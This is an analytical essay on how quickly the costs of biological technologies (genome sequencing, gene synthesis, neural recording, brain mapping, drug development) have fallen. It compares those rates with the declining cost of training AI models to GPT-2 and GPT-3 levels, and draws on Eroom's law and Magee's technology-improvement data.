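Ultima excludes these parts because its machine washes one kind of base over the wafer at a time. If the next four bases are all A, the strand takes on four at once, and the machine has to estimate the number from the brightness of the signal. Two As are about twice as bright as one, but twelve are only 9% brighter than eleven, so Ultima leaves out runs of more than twelve identical bases. Illumina's machine adds bases one at a time, so it doesn't have to estimate their number from brightness, and it did better on long repeats in Illumina's tests.

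Illumina has an obvious interest in the result, and the comparison isn't perfectly matched. Illumina used its own data at 35x coverage and its own analysis software, while the Ultima data had 40x coverage and came from a different program. The extra coverage should have helped Ultima, if anything. The ratios also make the difference in accuracy sound larger than it is. If Illumina's system gets 99.94% of single-base changes right, as the company says, the UG 100 would still get about 99.6% right with six times as many errors.

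Ultima isn't neutral either, since it chose the regions where it measures its own accuracy. It has since changed its sample preparation and now reads each piece of DNA from both ends, and it claims better coverage of repeats and of stretches rich in G and C, where Illumina had found gaps. The head of UMGC, which sells sequencing on the machine, says in Ultima's announcement that accuracy has improved markedly, but gives no figure. Illumina's error ratios are for the UG 100 with the earlier chemistry, so they can't be applied to the $60 genome.

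Illumina's standard genome also has gaps. In February 2026, the company launched TruPath Genome, which it advertises for its accuracy in the "dark regions" of the genome (Illumina, 2026). NHGRI's series is also less strict about quality than it looks. The standard for Sanger data was an error rate of at most 1% per base. The newer machines had no agreed measure, so the centres accepted the manufacturers' own quality scores as equivalent.

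The effect on price depends on what the buyer needs. More coverage corrects random errors at a predictable cost, with Ultima's price rising from $60 to $80 at 40x. It does much less for a stretch that the machine regularly misreads, because the extra reads tend to repeat the mistake. For a study of common variants across 100,000 people, a few missing regions may not matter, and $60 is a fair price for the reagents. A laboratory looking for a disease variant in one of those regions would have to sequence the sample again on another machine. If it used Illumina's for $200, the total would be $260, more than using Illumina alone.

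## Have other biological technologies become cheaper at a similar rate?

DNA sequencing has become cheaper unusually fast for a biological technology. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell 1.8x a year from 2001 to 2022, while methods for synthesizing genes, recording living brains and mapping brain tissue have mostly improved by 1.1x to 1.5x a year. New medicines became much more expensive to develop between 1950 and 2010, even though many drug research tools became far cheaper.

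### DNA synthesis

The best-known record of prices for custom-made DNA comes from Rob Carlson, a biotechnology analyst who began collecting figures in 2000. A 2006 article in *The Economist* made his charts widely known as "Carlson curves". Carlson (2022) says he got most of the data by telephoning people and searching technical notes, which limits its quality.

Manufacturers make short strands of DNA, called oligonucleotides, by adding one base at a time to strands fixed inside a small column. Some additions fail in every round, so errors build up with length. If 99% of additions worked, 37% of strands would be correct after 100 bases, but only about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. To make a whole gene, which often has a thousand bases or more, manufacturers join short strands and discard the faulty results. Because of this extra work, a base in a gene used to cost much more than a base in a short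 strand.

Carlson's figures give these rates:

| Period | Short strands, price per base | Annual factor | Whole genes, price per base | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2006 | $0.15 → $0.10 | 1.14x | $4.00 → $1.00 | 1.6x |
| 2006–2009 | $0.10 → $0.08 | 1.08x | $1.00 → $0.39 | 1.4x |
| 2009–2014 | $0.08 → $0.06 | 1.06x | $0.39 → $0.15 | 1.2x |
| 2014–2017 | $0.06 → $0.05 | 1.06x | $0.15 → $0.02 | 2.0x |
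| 2003–2017 | $0.15 → $0.05 | 1.08x | $4.00 → $0.02 | 1.5x |

Over the whole period, genes got cheaper slightly faster than Moore's law would predict, and short strands hardly got cheaper at all.

The steep fall in prices after 2014 is odd. Carlson (2014) had just reported in *Time for New DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Cost Curves* that prices were no longer dropping quickly. By 2017, a base in a gene also cost less than half as much as a base in the short strands from which manufacturers had traditionally built genes. Manufacturers could sell genes at that price only if they had a cheaper source of strands or were losing money, and both seem to have been true.

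The cheaper source is the array, a surface on which a machine makes many different strands side by side in tiny amounts. Carlson (2025) reports in *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* that manufacturers can now readily assemble genes from array-made strands. The price of those strands is uncertain, with industry claims ranging from $0.00001 to $0.001 per base. Compared with the 2003 column price of $0.15, these figures imply a fall of 1.3x to 1.5x a year.

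Column and array prices are not directly comparable, because a price per base counts the letters in the sequence but not how many copies the customer receives. Arrays supply far less DNA of each sequence, so part of the fall in price comes from customers receiving less DNA. This hardly matters for assembling a gene, because enzymes can copy the strands afterwards.

Even the column prices are uncertain. In *Guesstimating the Size of the Global Array Synthesis Market*, Carlson assumed $0.01 per base for a rough estimate of the 2014 market and noted that a customer might pay $0.05 to $0.10. His price series lists $0.06 for that year. At a cent per base, he estimated that manufacturers sold about 24 billion column-made bases, which would make the whole market worth only $240 million.

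### Why gene prices levelled off

Recent list prices are well above the $0.02 that Carlson recorded for 2017. Twist Bioscience, a large American manufacturer, charges $0.07 to $0.09 per base pair for most gene fragments. (A base pair is a base and its partner on the opposite strand, so a gene has as many base pairs as letters.) In January 2026, Elegen, a smaller competitor, announced prices starting at $0.07 for uncloned DNA and $0.12 for cloned genes. Its prices started at $0.15 in 2025. *Emerging biotech atlas part two*, from the European think tank CFG, gives a range of €0.10 to €0.30.

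Uncloned DNA costs less than a cloned gene because some of its molecules contain errors. Twist Bioscience's fragments have about one error per 7,500 bases, so roughly 18% of the molecules in a 1,500-base fragment contain at least one error. A cloned gene comes from a single molecule that the manufacturer has copied and checked.

If the 2026 price of a gene is $0.07 to $0.12, the cost has fallen about 1.2x a year since 2003 and less than 1.1x a year since 2014. Carlson's 2017 figure may reflect discounts that list prices leave out, or a price that a company couldn't sustain. The 1.5x rate in the table depends heavily on ending the series in 2017.

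Carlson blames the economics of the business for much of the trouble. A chip maker improves its products by putting more transistors in each one, so demand for better devices is also demand for more transistors. By contrast, a company that wants a microbe to produce a drug may order many versions of a gene while it is experimenting. Once it has chosen one, as Carlson explains in *On DNA and Transistors*, the microbe copies the gene every time it reproduces, so the company needs no more synthetic DNA for that product.

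The amount of DNA sold has grown, but the average price has fallen about as fast. As best Carlson could tell in 2022, the industry's revenue had hardly grown in ten years. Most companies that once offered synthesis as a service no longer exist. Some sold DNA below cost, either to attract customers for other services or to keep their factories busy enough for their own projects. Manufacturers also had little reason to develop machines for sale, and Carlson has found no performance figures for a new commercial synthesiser since 2008.

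Prices may rise when a company that sells below cost goes bankrupt or stops subsidising its customers, even though the technology hasn't got worse. Carlson expects occasional increases for this reason. He also thinks steady growth would need a product whose value depends on the number of bases made, and his best candidate is DNA data storage.

### Recording from living brains

Neuroscience has a trend similar to Moore's law in the number of neurons that researchers can record at once. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording surveyed 56 studies, going back to the 1950s, that used electrodes to detect the electrical pulses of individual neurons. They found that the largest number of neurons recorded at once had doubled every 7.4 years, or grown 1.10x a year. The cost per neuron would have fallen by the same factor each year if the price of an experiment had stayed constant, but nobody has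 shown that it did.

*Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026) reports that an earlier prediction of recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years has largely held. Laboratories now routinely record from hundreds or thousands of neurons, and many use Neuropixels, thin silicon probes with thousands of recording sites.

Progress in electrode recording may have sped up a little. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) fits a doubling time of 5.2 years (1.14x a year) to recordings made since 1990, and reports that Stevenson has shortened his own estimate to six years. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* still gives about seven years.

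Optical recording has improved much faster. Calcium enters neurons when they are active, so researchers make neurons glow in response to calcium and film them through a microscope. In the same analysis, the number of neurons recorded this way doubled every 1.6 years, growing 1.5x a year. The largest recordings now cover about a million neurons in a mouse, roughly 1% of its brain.

But imaging a neuron yields less information than recording from it with an electrode. Imaging has poorer time resolution, as Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2021) point out in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*, and a microscope can't see deep into the brain. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) makes the more general point that "recording from N neurons" has come to mean different things as methods have multiplied.

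*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) corrects for speed by multiplying the number of neurons by the number of useful measurements per second, up to a limit of 200. A million neurons filmed five times a second count as 5 million measurements per second, while five thousand neurons recorded with electrodes at the 200 limit count as 1 million. The optical recording has 200 times as many neurons but only five times as much data. On this measure, recording has improved about a hundredfold since 2008, or 1.3x a year. That seems fairer than 1.5x, though it doesn't account for how long each recording lasts.

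### Mapping dead brains

Dead brains are easier to measure than living ones. Electrodes displace living tissue, and light from a microscope scatters in it and heats it. Researchers who only want a map of the neurons and their connections can preserve a brain, slice it and work on many pieces in parallel. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, argue that this is why imaging is getting exponentially cheaper while live recording improves slowly. The paper's chart of the trend mixes several kinds of imaging with different levels of detail, so it doesn't give a clear rate of cost decline.

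Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the full cost of mapping a neuron, from preparing the tissue to checking the result. In 2025 dollars, it fell from about $16,500 for the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose map appeared in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. The cost fell 165-fold in 39 years, or by a factor of 1.14 a year.

The total cost of a map has not fallen because, as with AI training, researchers have used the lower unit cost to attempt bigger projects. Mapping the worm's 302 neurons cost about $5 million, while mapping a zebrafish larva's roughly 100,000 neurons at $100 each comes to $10 million. A mouse brain has about 100 million neurons by Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, so mapping it at the zebrafish price would cost $10 billion. The real cost with today's methods would probably be higher, because mouse neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes.

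Part of the saving came from AI. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. The latest software makes at least ten times fewer of the most important errors than earlier programs, which has brought the cost of proofreading down to about that of imaging. Even if proofreading became free, the cost per neuron would fall by at most half unless imaging also got cheaper.

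Understanding what a brain does also hasn't become as cheap as mapping it. Kording and colleagues write that detailed images have so far revealed little about local neuronal physiology, such as how strongly one neuron affects another. Simulating a brain requires those measurements as well as the wiring.

### Eroom's law

Drug development shows the largest gap between the cost of tools and the cost of results. In 2012, Jack Scannell and three co-authors coined the term Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards) for the fall in the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research and development. According to Scannell's *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, this number fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. It halved every nine years, so real spending per approved drug rose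 about 8% a year.

The industry didn't produce fewer drugs. The FDA approved 20 to 30 a year until about 2010, while research spending kept growing.

The 2012 paper proposed four causes:

- New drugs must compete with all the old ones. The paper called this the "better than the Beatles" problem: selling new pop songs would be hard if every Beatles record were free and nobody grew tired of them.
- Regulators have grown more cautious. A drug that harms patients leads to new requirements, and a run of safe drugs rarely leads to their removal.
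- While profits were high, companies tended to throw money at research, adding staff and projects that produced few extra drugs.
- Companies put too much faith in basic biology and in testing huge numbers of compounds. They expected these methods to raise the odds of success in patients, and mostly they didn't.

In a later essay, Scannell gives the most weight to competition from old drugs. When a patent expires, other companies can sell the same medicine as a generic, often for around 10% of the original price. Generics made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%. Once a disease has good, cheap treatments, companies can earn little from a slightly better one, so they move to diseases that earlier researchers failed to treat, such as advanced Alzheimer's.

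The cost of drug development described by Eroom's law is closer to a frontier cost than to a fixed-level cost, because each new drug has to do something that existing drugs don't, and that gets harder as existing drugs improve. The closest match in medicine to reproducing an old AI model is making a generic drug, which does get much cheaper. Comparing the cost of a new drug with the cost of retraining GPT-2 would mean comparing a frontier cost with a fixed-level cost.

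The law also counts every approval equally, though the evidence the FDA requires has changed a great deal since the 1960s. Some of the extra cost comes from better protection for patients. Scannell thinks the ways researchers could test drugs on people in the 1950s and 1960s may have been extremely productive but would horrify us today.

### Why cheaper tools did not make cheaper drugs

Between 2001 and 2011, the cost of sequencing a genome fell about 9,000-fold. At the rate of Eroom's law, the cost of developing a drug would have roughly doubled over the nine years to 2010. Other tools also improved. High-throughput screening lets a laboratory test large numbers of compounds automatically, and computers took over much of molecular design.

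Scannell's explanation is that these tools make candidates cheaper to produce, while the expensive problem is identifying which will work in people. Before a human trial, a company tests a compound in cells, animals or computer simulations. Scannell uses "predictive validity" to mean a test's ability to rank compounds by how well they would work in patients, and argues that it usually matters more than testing tens or even hundreds of times as many compounds.

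Suppose that 1 compound in 1,000 would work in patients, and that a laboratory can choose between two tests. Both pass 90% of the compounds that work. The better test also passes 1% of those that don't, and the worse test passes 5%.

| | Better test | Worse test |
|---|---|---|
| Working compounds passed, per 1,000 tested | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Useless compounds passed, per 1,000 tested | 10 | 50 |
| Human trials needed per working drug | 12 | 57 |

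With the worse test, the company needs nearly five times as many human trials for each drug. Screening a million compounds instead of a thousand doesn't help, because the share of useless compounds among those that pass stays the same.

According to Scannell, the best tests worked so well that companies no longer have much use for them. Infecting an animal with bacteria was a good way to find antibiotics, so researchers found nearly all of today's antibiotics before 1970, and those drugs are now cheap generics. The remaining diseases are those without a good test, including Alzheimer's and many advanced cancers. As of 2018, companies had about 1,500 cancer compounds in human trials, chosen with cell and animal tests that Scannell says nearly everyone involved considers inadequate.

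Part of the reason is that better tests are hard to profit from. A company can patent a new molecule. But if it develops a better model of a disease and uses it to discover how to treat that disease, its competitors can read the trial results and design their own drugs.

This explanation fits the history well, but the decline in predictive validity is hard to measure across an industry. Competition from generics would have raised costs even if the tests had stayed as predictive as before.

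### After 2010

The decline stopped around 2010. Annual approvals have roughly doubled since then, and the number of drugs per billion dollars rose modestly, according to a 2020 study by Ringel and colleagues that Scannell describes. The recovery is uneven and small compared with the hundredfold fall before it. The FDA approved only 37 new drugs in 2022, the fewest since 2016.

Cheaper genetics probably helped. When a disease comes from a fault in one gene, researchers can identify the patients who share the fault and build a laboratory model that behaves much like the disease. Tests on such models are relatively good at predicting results in patients. But many of these diseases are rare, and the same methods have helped much less with common illnesses, because these usually depend on many genes and on how people live.

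This shift makes the recovery look better than it is, because fewer patients are now eligible for each new drug. If a company spends half as much on each approval but each drug is suitable for half as many people, the cost per eligible patient hasn't changed. But a drug for a disease that previously had no treatment may do each patient more good than another drug for high blood pressure, and neither measure reflects that.

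### What AI could change

Scannell expected AI to be useful in drug development but to have only a modest effect on the industry's productivity in the near term. AI had made the most progress in chemistry, including predicting protein shapes, and chemistry was already getting easier. Predicting which drugs would help patients was still the hard part. AI systems learn to do this from data, but for the diseases where new drugs are most needed, much of the data comes from the same poor laboratory models that have misled human researchers.

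To see why it matters where AI helps, suppose finding a candidate costs $20 million, testing it in people costs $100 million on average, and one candidate in ten succeeds.

| Change | Cost per approved drug |
|---|---|
| None | $1.2 billion |
| Finding candidates becomes ten times cheaper | $1.02 billion |
| One candidate in five succeeds | $600 million |
| Both | $510 million |

Making the search for candidates ten times cheaper reduces the total cost by 15%. Doubling the success rate halves it.

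Scannell wrote before 2025, and AI has improved greatly since then. His argument about data doesn't depend much on how capable the AI is, but it would weaken if researchers collected better data. Kording and colleagues propose collecting such data for the brain by measuring how tissue samples respond to drugs and other disturbances, and imaging the molecules in the same samples. They would then train a model to predict the responses from the images, so that researchers could estimate how a drug would change the activity of a brain circuit before giving it to patients. These paired measurements don't yet exist on a large enough scale.

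Any effect of AI tools on the cost of approved drugs will take years to appear. Kording and colleagues note that a brain drug that fails late in trials often wastes a decade of work. On that timescale, many of the drugs companies selected with the AI tools of 2025 would not reach the FDA until the 2030s. Savings in the search for candidates can appear much sooner, but they are a poor guide to the cost of an approved drug.

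## Do training costs fall faster than the costs of biological technologies?

Since 2019, the cost of training a model to GPT-2's or GPT-3's level has fallen much faster than the cost of sequencing a genome, making a gene or developing a drug. Sequencing costs once fell even faster, but only for about four years, while laboratories were switching to a new method. AI's lead over sequencing also depends partly on leaving the pay of the people who train the models out of training costs.

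### The rates in one table

An annual factor below 1 means that the cost rose.

| What is held fixed | Period | Start → end | What the figures cover | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 44-fold less compute | Compute only | 1.7x (about 2.4x in dollars at Moore's law) |
| GPT-2's CORE score | 2019–Jan 2026 | $43,000 → $73 | Chip rental for the final run | 2.5x |
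| GPT-3's multiple-choice scores | 2020–2026 | $4.6–12 million → $4,600–10,700 | Chip rental for the final run | 2.8x–3.9x |
| Human genome, whole series | Sep 2001–May 2022 | $95.3 million → $525 | Production, including staff | 1.8x |
| Human genome, fastest years | Jul 2007–Jul 2011 | $8.9 million → $10,500 | Production, including staff | 5.4x |
| Human genome, last decade of the series | Apr 2012–May 2022 | $5,900 → $525 | Production, including staff | 1.3x |
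| Human genome, recent | May 2022–Oct 2026 | $525 → $92–111 | Production cost, then a price without sample preparation | 1.4x–1.5x |
| One base of a gene | 2003–2017 | $4.00 → $0.02 | Price to the customer | 1.5x |
| One base of a gene | 2003–2026 | $4.00 → $0.07–0.12 | Price to the customer | 1.2x |
| One approved drug | 1950–2010 | About 100 times dearer | Research spending after inflation | 0.93x |

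Small differences in the last column compound quickly. Over ten years, a cost that falls 2.5x a year falls about 9,500-fold, compared with about 360-fold at 1.8x a year and about sixfold at 1.2x a year.

The drug figure is more like the cost of training a frontier model than the cost of reaching a fixed performance level. Gene synthesis is a fairer comparison, and AI training costs fall much faster than gene prices, which fell only 2.0x a year even in their best three years, from 2014 to 2017. Of the biological technologies compared here, only sequencing comes close to AI's rate of decline.

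### Other baselines and matched years

The cost of reaching GPT-3's level fell faster than the cost of sequencing, even on the lowest published estimate of what GPT-3 cost to train. If it had fallen only 1.8x a year, as sequencing did, it would have dropped about 30-fold over 5.8 years. GPT-3 would then have cost at most $320,000, less than a tenth of that estimate.

An error in the estimate of today's cost is more plausible. A 30-fold fall from the $4.6 million baseline would put that cost at about $150,000, which is 14 to 33 times what CloverLM cost. A model that also matched GPT-3 on recalling facts and completing passages might conceivably cost that much. The GPT-2 figure is safer, because a fall of 1.8x a year would put the 2026 cost at $700, and Karpathy had already paid about that much in 2024.

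The baseline for sequencing is also open to dispute. The American think tank ITIF (2018) gives a cost of $300 million in 2000 and $1,500 in 2016, a fall of 2.1x a year. This rate is higher mostly because the period ends in 2016. If it is extended to 2022, when the cost was $525, the rate is again 1.8x.

Comparing the same calendar years widens AI's lead:

| Years | Training to a fixed level | Sequencing a genome |
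|---|---|---|
| 2012–2019 | 1.7x in compute, about 2.4x in dollars (AlexNet) | 1.3x |
| 2019–2026 | 2.5x (GPT-2) | 1.3x–1.4x |
| 2020–2026 | 2.8x–3.9x (GPT-3) | 1.3x |

The last two sequencing rates are probably a little high because they end with the University of Minnesota's price, which leaves out sample preparation. The matched periods favour AI because they all begin after the steepest fall in sequencing costs. No comparable training series covers 2007 to 2011.

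### Technologies of the same age

Costs often fall fastest just after a new method appears, so matching calendar years may be unfair to sequencing. Laboratories switched to massively parallel sequencing around January 2008. The Transformer appeared in 2017, two years before GPT-2 and three before GPT-3. Here are the same costs measured from similar points:

| Start of the period | Length | Total fall | Annual factor |
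|---|---|---|---|
| Sequencing, just before the switch (July 2007) | 7 years | 1,600- to 2,200-fold | 2.9x–3.0x |
| Sequencing, just after it (October 2008) | 6.8 years | 250-fold | 2.3x |
| Sequencing, three and a half years after it (July 2011) | 6.1 years | 9-fold | 1.4x |
| GPT-2 level, two years after the Transformer | 7 years | 590-fold | 2.5x |
| GPT-3 level, three years after the Transformer | 5.8 years | 430- to 2,600-fold | 2.8x–3.9x |

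In the seven years from July 2007, the cost of sequencing a genome fell further than the cost of training GPT-2 did in its seven years. But the sequencing period includes the gain from switching to a new method, whereas GPT-2 was already a Transformer. Starting in October 2008 removes most of that gain and brings the rate for sequencing to 2.3x, just below GPT-2's. Even that rate is somewhat high because the period ends just after the sudden fall of 2015, and ending it one quarter earlier gives 2.0x.

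AI training costs have also had a short period of rapid decline. Hernandez and Brown found that the Transformer needed 61 times less compute than a model from three years earlier to reach the same quality of machine translation. That is a fall of 3.9x a year in compute, or about 5.6x a year in dollars if chips improved at the pace of Moore's law. The dollar rate is almost the same as sequencing's 5.4x, although it is based on only two models and covers a shorter period.

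Sequencing and AI training look much alike in their best years, but the fall in sequencing costs then slowed. Three and a half years after its change of method, sequencing was getting cheaper by only 1.4x a year, while training to GPT-3's level has kept getting cheaper by roughly 3x a year for almost six years.

### Counting the same costs

NHGRI's sequencing costs include staff and overheads. The training costs cover only chip rental, which pays for the machines and electricity but not for the people running them. Neither includes the cost of developing new methods, so a fair comparison would add to the training costs the labour of carrying out a known training recipe, but not the research behind it.

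That labour could matter a great deal at GPT-2's level, because the computing now costs so little. Suppose, for illustration, that staff doubled the 2019 cost to $86,000, and that training the model in 2026 takes one day of an engineer's time at $800. The total then falls from $86,000 to $873, or 1.9x a year. If the work takes two days, the rate drops to just under 1.8x, which is no longer faster than the long-run rate for sequencing but is still faster than the rate for sequencing over the same years.

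The result for GPT-3's level is less sensitive to the cost of experiments. GPT-3 cost an estimated $49 million, including failed runs and preliminary experiments. For the full cost of reaching its level to have fallen only 1.8x a year, CloverLM would have to have cost about $1.6 million, including experiments. Schultheis and colleagues haven't published that total, but $1.6 million would be a lot for a project whose final run cost about $10,000 at most. If GPT-3 cost $15 million, the low end of the estimated range, CloverLM would have to have cost only $500,000, which is more plausible.

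The two fields also report different kinds of figures. NHGRI's are averages over large centres, some of which kept using old machines, while the AI figures are record lows set by people trying to spend as little as possible. Luo and colleagues estimate that two ordinary models not much larger than theirs cost over 100 times as much to train.

Using the lowest advertised price for sequencing as well doesn't change much. The cost still falls 1.8x a year, from $95.3 million in 2001 to Ultima's $60 in 2026, even though the $60 covers only reagents.

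### Is a score as fixed a product as a genome?

Laboratories can check the accuracy of genome sequencing by sequencing a reference sample and counting the errors against its known sequence. There is no similar list of everything GPT-3 could do, so "GPT-3's level" means its performance on whichever tests someone chose to run.

A high score on one kind of test is weak evidence of other abilities. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Yet the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, got 50.6% right, compared with 90.1% for humans. CloverLM's abilities are similarly uneven, on a smaller scale.

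The quality of sequencing has also changed over time, mostly for the better. A talk summarised by the US National Academies reported that accuracy has greatly improved overall. In a recent test of sequencing methods, the systems had F1 scores of 0.9 or higher. (F1 combines the share of real variants that a system finds with the share of its reported variants that are real, and 1 is perfect.) If genome sequencing is better today than in 2008, the cost of sequencing a genome to the 2008 standard has fallen by more than the series suggests.

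The two errors probably make the gap in the first table too large. A cheap model that matches GPT-3 on a few tests is probably worse than GPT-3, so the table overstates the fall in training cost, and it understates the fall in sequencing cost because sequenced genomes are now better. The first error is less of a concern for GPT-2's level, because CORE averages 22 tests and the later nanochat models beat GPT-2 by a reasonable margin.

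### Thirty measured technologies

Christopher Magee of MIT and his colleagues have collected long-run data on many technologies to see how often they improve as fast as sequencing and AI have. Their 2016 study covered 28 technologies. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (Benson and Magee, 2018) reports that the improvement rates in that study ranged from 3.1% to 65% a year.

For each technology, the researchers chose a measure of what users want, usually per dollar or per unit of weight or volume. They then fitted this equation to the best values achieved up to each date:

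**performance = starting performance × e^(k × years)**

They express the rate k as a percentage, but it isn't quite the usual yearly percentage because growth compounds continuously. A rate of 29.3% means that performance rises by a factor of e^0.293, or 1.34, each year.

Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, published the data and extended the list to 30. These are some of the results:

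| Technology | What was measured | Years | Rate | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunications | Capacity × distance per dollar | 1988–2002 | 65.1% | 1.92x |
| Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) | Resolution × speed per dollar | 1980–2006 | 47.5% | 1.61x |
| Computed tomography (CT) | Resolution × speed | 1971–2006 | 36.7% | 1.44x |
| Computer processors | Transistors per chip | 1972–2006 | 36.3% | 1.44x |
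| Genome sequencing | Bases per dollar | 1970–2004 | 29.3% | 1.34x |
| Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 1968–2009 | 9.5% | 1.10x |
| Hybrid corn | Bushels per acre | 1996–2015 | 1.2% | 1.01x |

Sequencing ranks below computer processors in this list only because its data end in 2004, three years before the steep fall in cost began. Its rate is also based on only seven data points. NHGRI's cost per million bases fell 1.9x a year from 2001 to 2022, which is 64% in Magee's units. At that rate, sequencing would nearly match optical telecommunications, the technology at the top of the list.

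The same conversion gives 92% for GPT-2's level and 103% to 136% for GPT-3's, higher than any of the 30 rates. But most of the 30 cover decades, including slow years, while the AI rates cover six or seven years. The choice of years can change a rate a lot. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (Woo and Magee, 2017) gives a rate of 26% for the speed of wireless data transmission since 1946, while Triulzi and Magee's rate for the same measure since 1970 is 50.4%.

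The 47.5% rate for MRI is based on resolution multiplied by speed and divided by price, so it doesn't show that MRI got cheaper almost as fast as sequencing. A new scanner with twice the resolution and twice the speed of the old one would score four times as high even if its price were the same. The CT measure leaves out price. Woo and Magee also show that the MRI rate comes from only six data points.

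Some biological technologies, such as corn, improve slowly. Corn yields grow 1.2% a year, according to data from *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017), so a field's output takes almost 60 years to double. Each test takes a growing season, and sunlight, water and soil limit how much a better variety can produce.

### Predicting rates from patents

Most technologies have no long record of cost or performance. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) therefore predicts improvement rates from patents. It uses two official classification systems to sort 5 million American patents, granted from 1976 to 2015, into 1,757 technologies. For example, one technology consists of patents that both systems classify under internal combustion engines.

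They then measured how central each patent is in the network of citations, meaning how often it lies on the chains that link other patents. Older patents and those in busy fields naturally collect more citations. To correct for this, the researchers compared the real network with 1,000 reshuffled versions and ranked each patent on a scale from 0 to 1. The average for a technology goes into an equation that they had fitted to the 30 measured technologies:

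**predicted rate = e^(6.217 × average centrality − 4.974) × a correction factor**

Before the correction, the equation gives a rate of 15% for an average centrality of 0.5 and 29% for 0.6. It is based on the idea that technologies with central patents draw more on advances elsewhere.

By this method, most technologies improve slowly. The average rate is 19% a year, and more than 60% of the technologies improve by less than 12.5% a year. Only 201 exceed 36.5%, the rate the researchers use for computer chips. They write that nearly all of these fast technologies depend on software. That is true of the top 20, but only 106 of the 201 are classed as computers and communications, though software may well be important in many of the others, such as engine control.

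Among the 50 largest technologies, medical devices and diagnostics come out near the middle, and medicines and enzyme methods near the bottom:

| Technology | Predicted rate | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnostics | 23.1% | 1.26x |
| Delivering drugs through catheters and stents | 20.8% | 1.23x |
| Electrosurgery | 19.0% | 1.21x |
| Surface-active medicines | 8.9% | 1.09x |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% | 1.07x |
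| Enzyme methods for making, detecting and copying biological molecules | 5.6% | 1.06x |

Enzyme methods are the slowest to improve of the 50 largest technologies, although they include the kind of chemistry that sequencing and gene synthesis depend on. This ranking is hard to reconcile with the actual prices of sequencing and gene synthesis.

The predictions are often wrong even for the 30 technologies used to fit the equation. Triulzi and Magee, who used a closely related measure of centrality, list predicted and measured rates of 12.4% and 29.3% for genome sequencing, 4.8% and 1.2% for hybrid corn, and 102% and 33% for electronic computation. Errors are probably at least as large for technologies without any measurements.

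The equation also can't predict a decline, because e raised to any power is positive. The predicted 7.1% for pharmaceuticals therefore doesn't contradict Eroom's law, under which the cost of an approved drug rose by about 8% a year. Patents reflect new compounds and methods, which can improve while approved drugs get more expensive.

An earlier patent method gave very different results for drugs. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) found a correlation of 0.76 between measured improvement rates and how often other inventors cite a technology's patents within three years. *Decomposition and Analysis of Technological domains for better understanding of Technological Structure* (Guo, Park and Magee, 2016) used this count and the patents' average publication year to predict rates for seven groups of drugs. The predictions ranged from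 16% for high blood pressure drugs to 37% for Parkinson's and asthma drugs, which implies that Parkinson's drugs improve as fast as computer chips. The predicted rate for Alzheimer's drugs was 25%, although Scannell names Alzheimer's as a disease that companies have repeatedly failed to treat.

The equation adds 1.55 percentage points to the predicted rate for each year that the average patent is newer. The asthma patents are on average 8.5 years newer than the high blood pressure patents, which accounts for 13 of the 21 points between their predicted rates. A busy new field can therefore get a high predicted rate before it has produced any better drugs.

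Even the highest predicted rates are difficult to interpret. Network management software, the fastest technology in the 2020 study, has a predicted rate of 228.8%. That means a 9.9x improvement each year if the rate is the k in Magee's equation, or 3.3x if it is an ordinary yearly percentage, as the researchers describe it. Since the method overestimated the rate for electronic computation threefold, neither figure is good evidence that ordinary software improves faster than AI training.

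### Technologies with separable parts

Costs may fall at different rates because some technologies are easier to improve one part at a time. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) examines this with a simple model. In the model, a technology has many parts, each with its own cost, and changing one part also affects some of the others. Each time, an inventor picks a part at random and draws new random costs for that part and every part it affects. The inventor keeps the change only if the combined cost of those parts falls.

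After many attempts, the total cost follows this rule:

**cost ∝ attempts^(−1 ÷ (difficulty × d))**

Here d is the number of parts that each change affects, including the part itself, and difficulty measures how hard it is to improve a single part. With a difficulty of 1, the rule gives:

| Parts affected (d) | Cost after twice as many attempts | Attempts needed for a tenfold fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
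| 1 | 50% | 10 times as many |
| 2 | 71% | 100 times as many |
| 3 | 79% | 1,000 times as many |
| 5 | 87% | 100,000 times as many |

A random change rarely improves several parts at once. Once costs have fallen tenfold, a random change is ten times less likely to reduce them further if it affects one part, and 1,000 times less likely if it affects three.

Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested whether interactions between a technology's parts slow its improvement, using 27 technologies. They read patents to find words that signal unwanted effects of one part on another, such as "prevent" and "undesirable". They kept six of 30 candidate words and counted them in each technology's patents. Technologies with fewer of these words improved faster. The correlation was 0.56, so the word count accounts for about a third of the variation in rates.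 This is decent support, though counting words is a crude way to measure how parts interact.

Basnet and Magee also give a physical reason for the difference. Computer chips use very little power to process information, so designers can isolate the parts from one another. Engines and other machines handle a lot of power, which produces heat, vibration and other side effects that spread to other parts. The same reasoning seems to apply to drugs, since a molecule that reaches one organ usually reaches many others.

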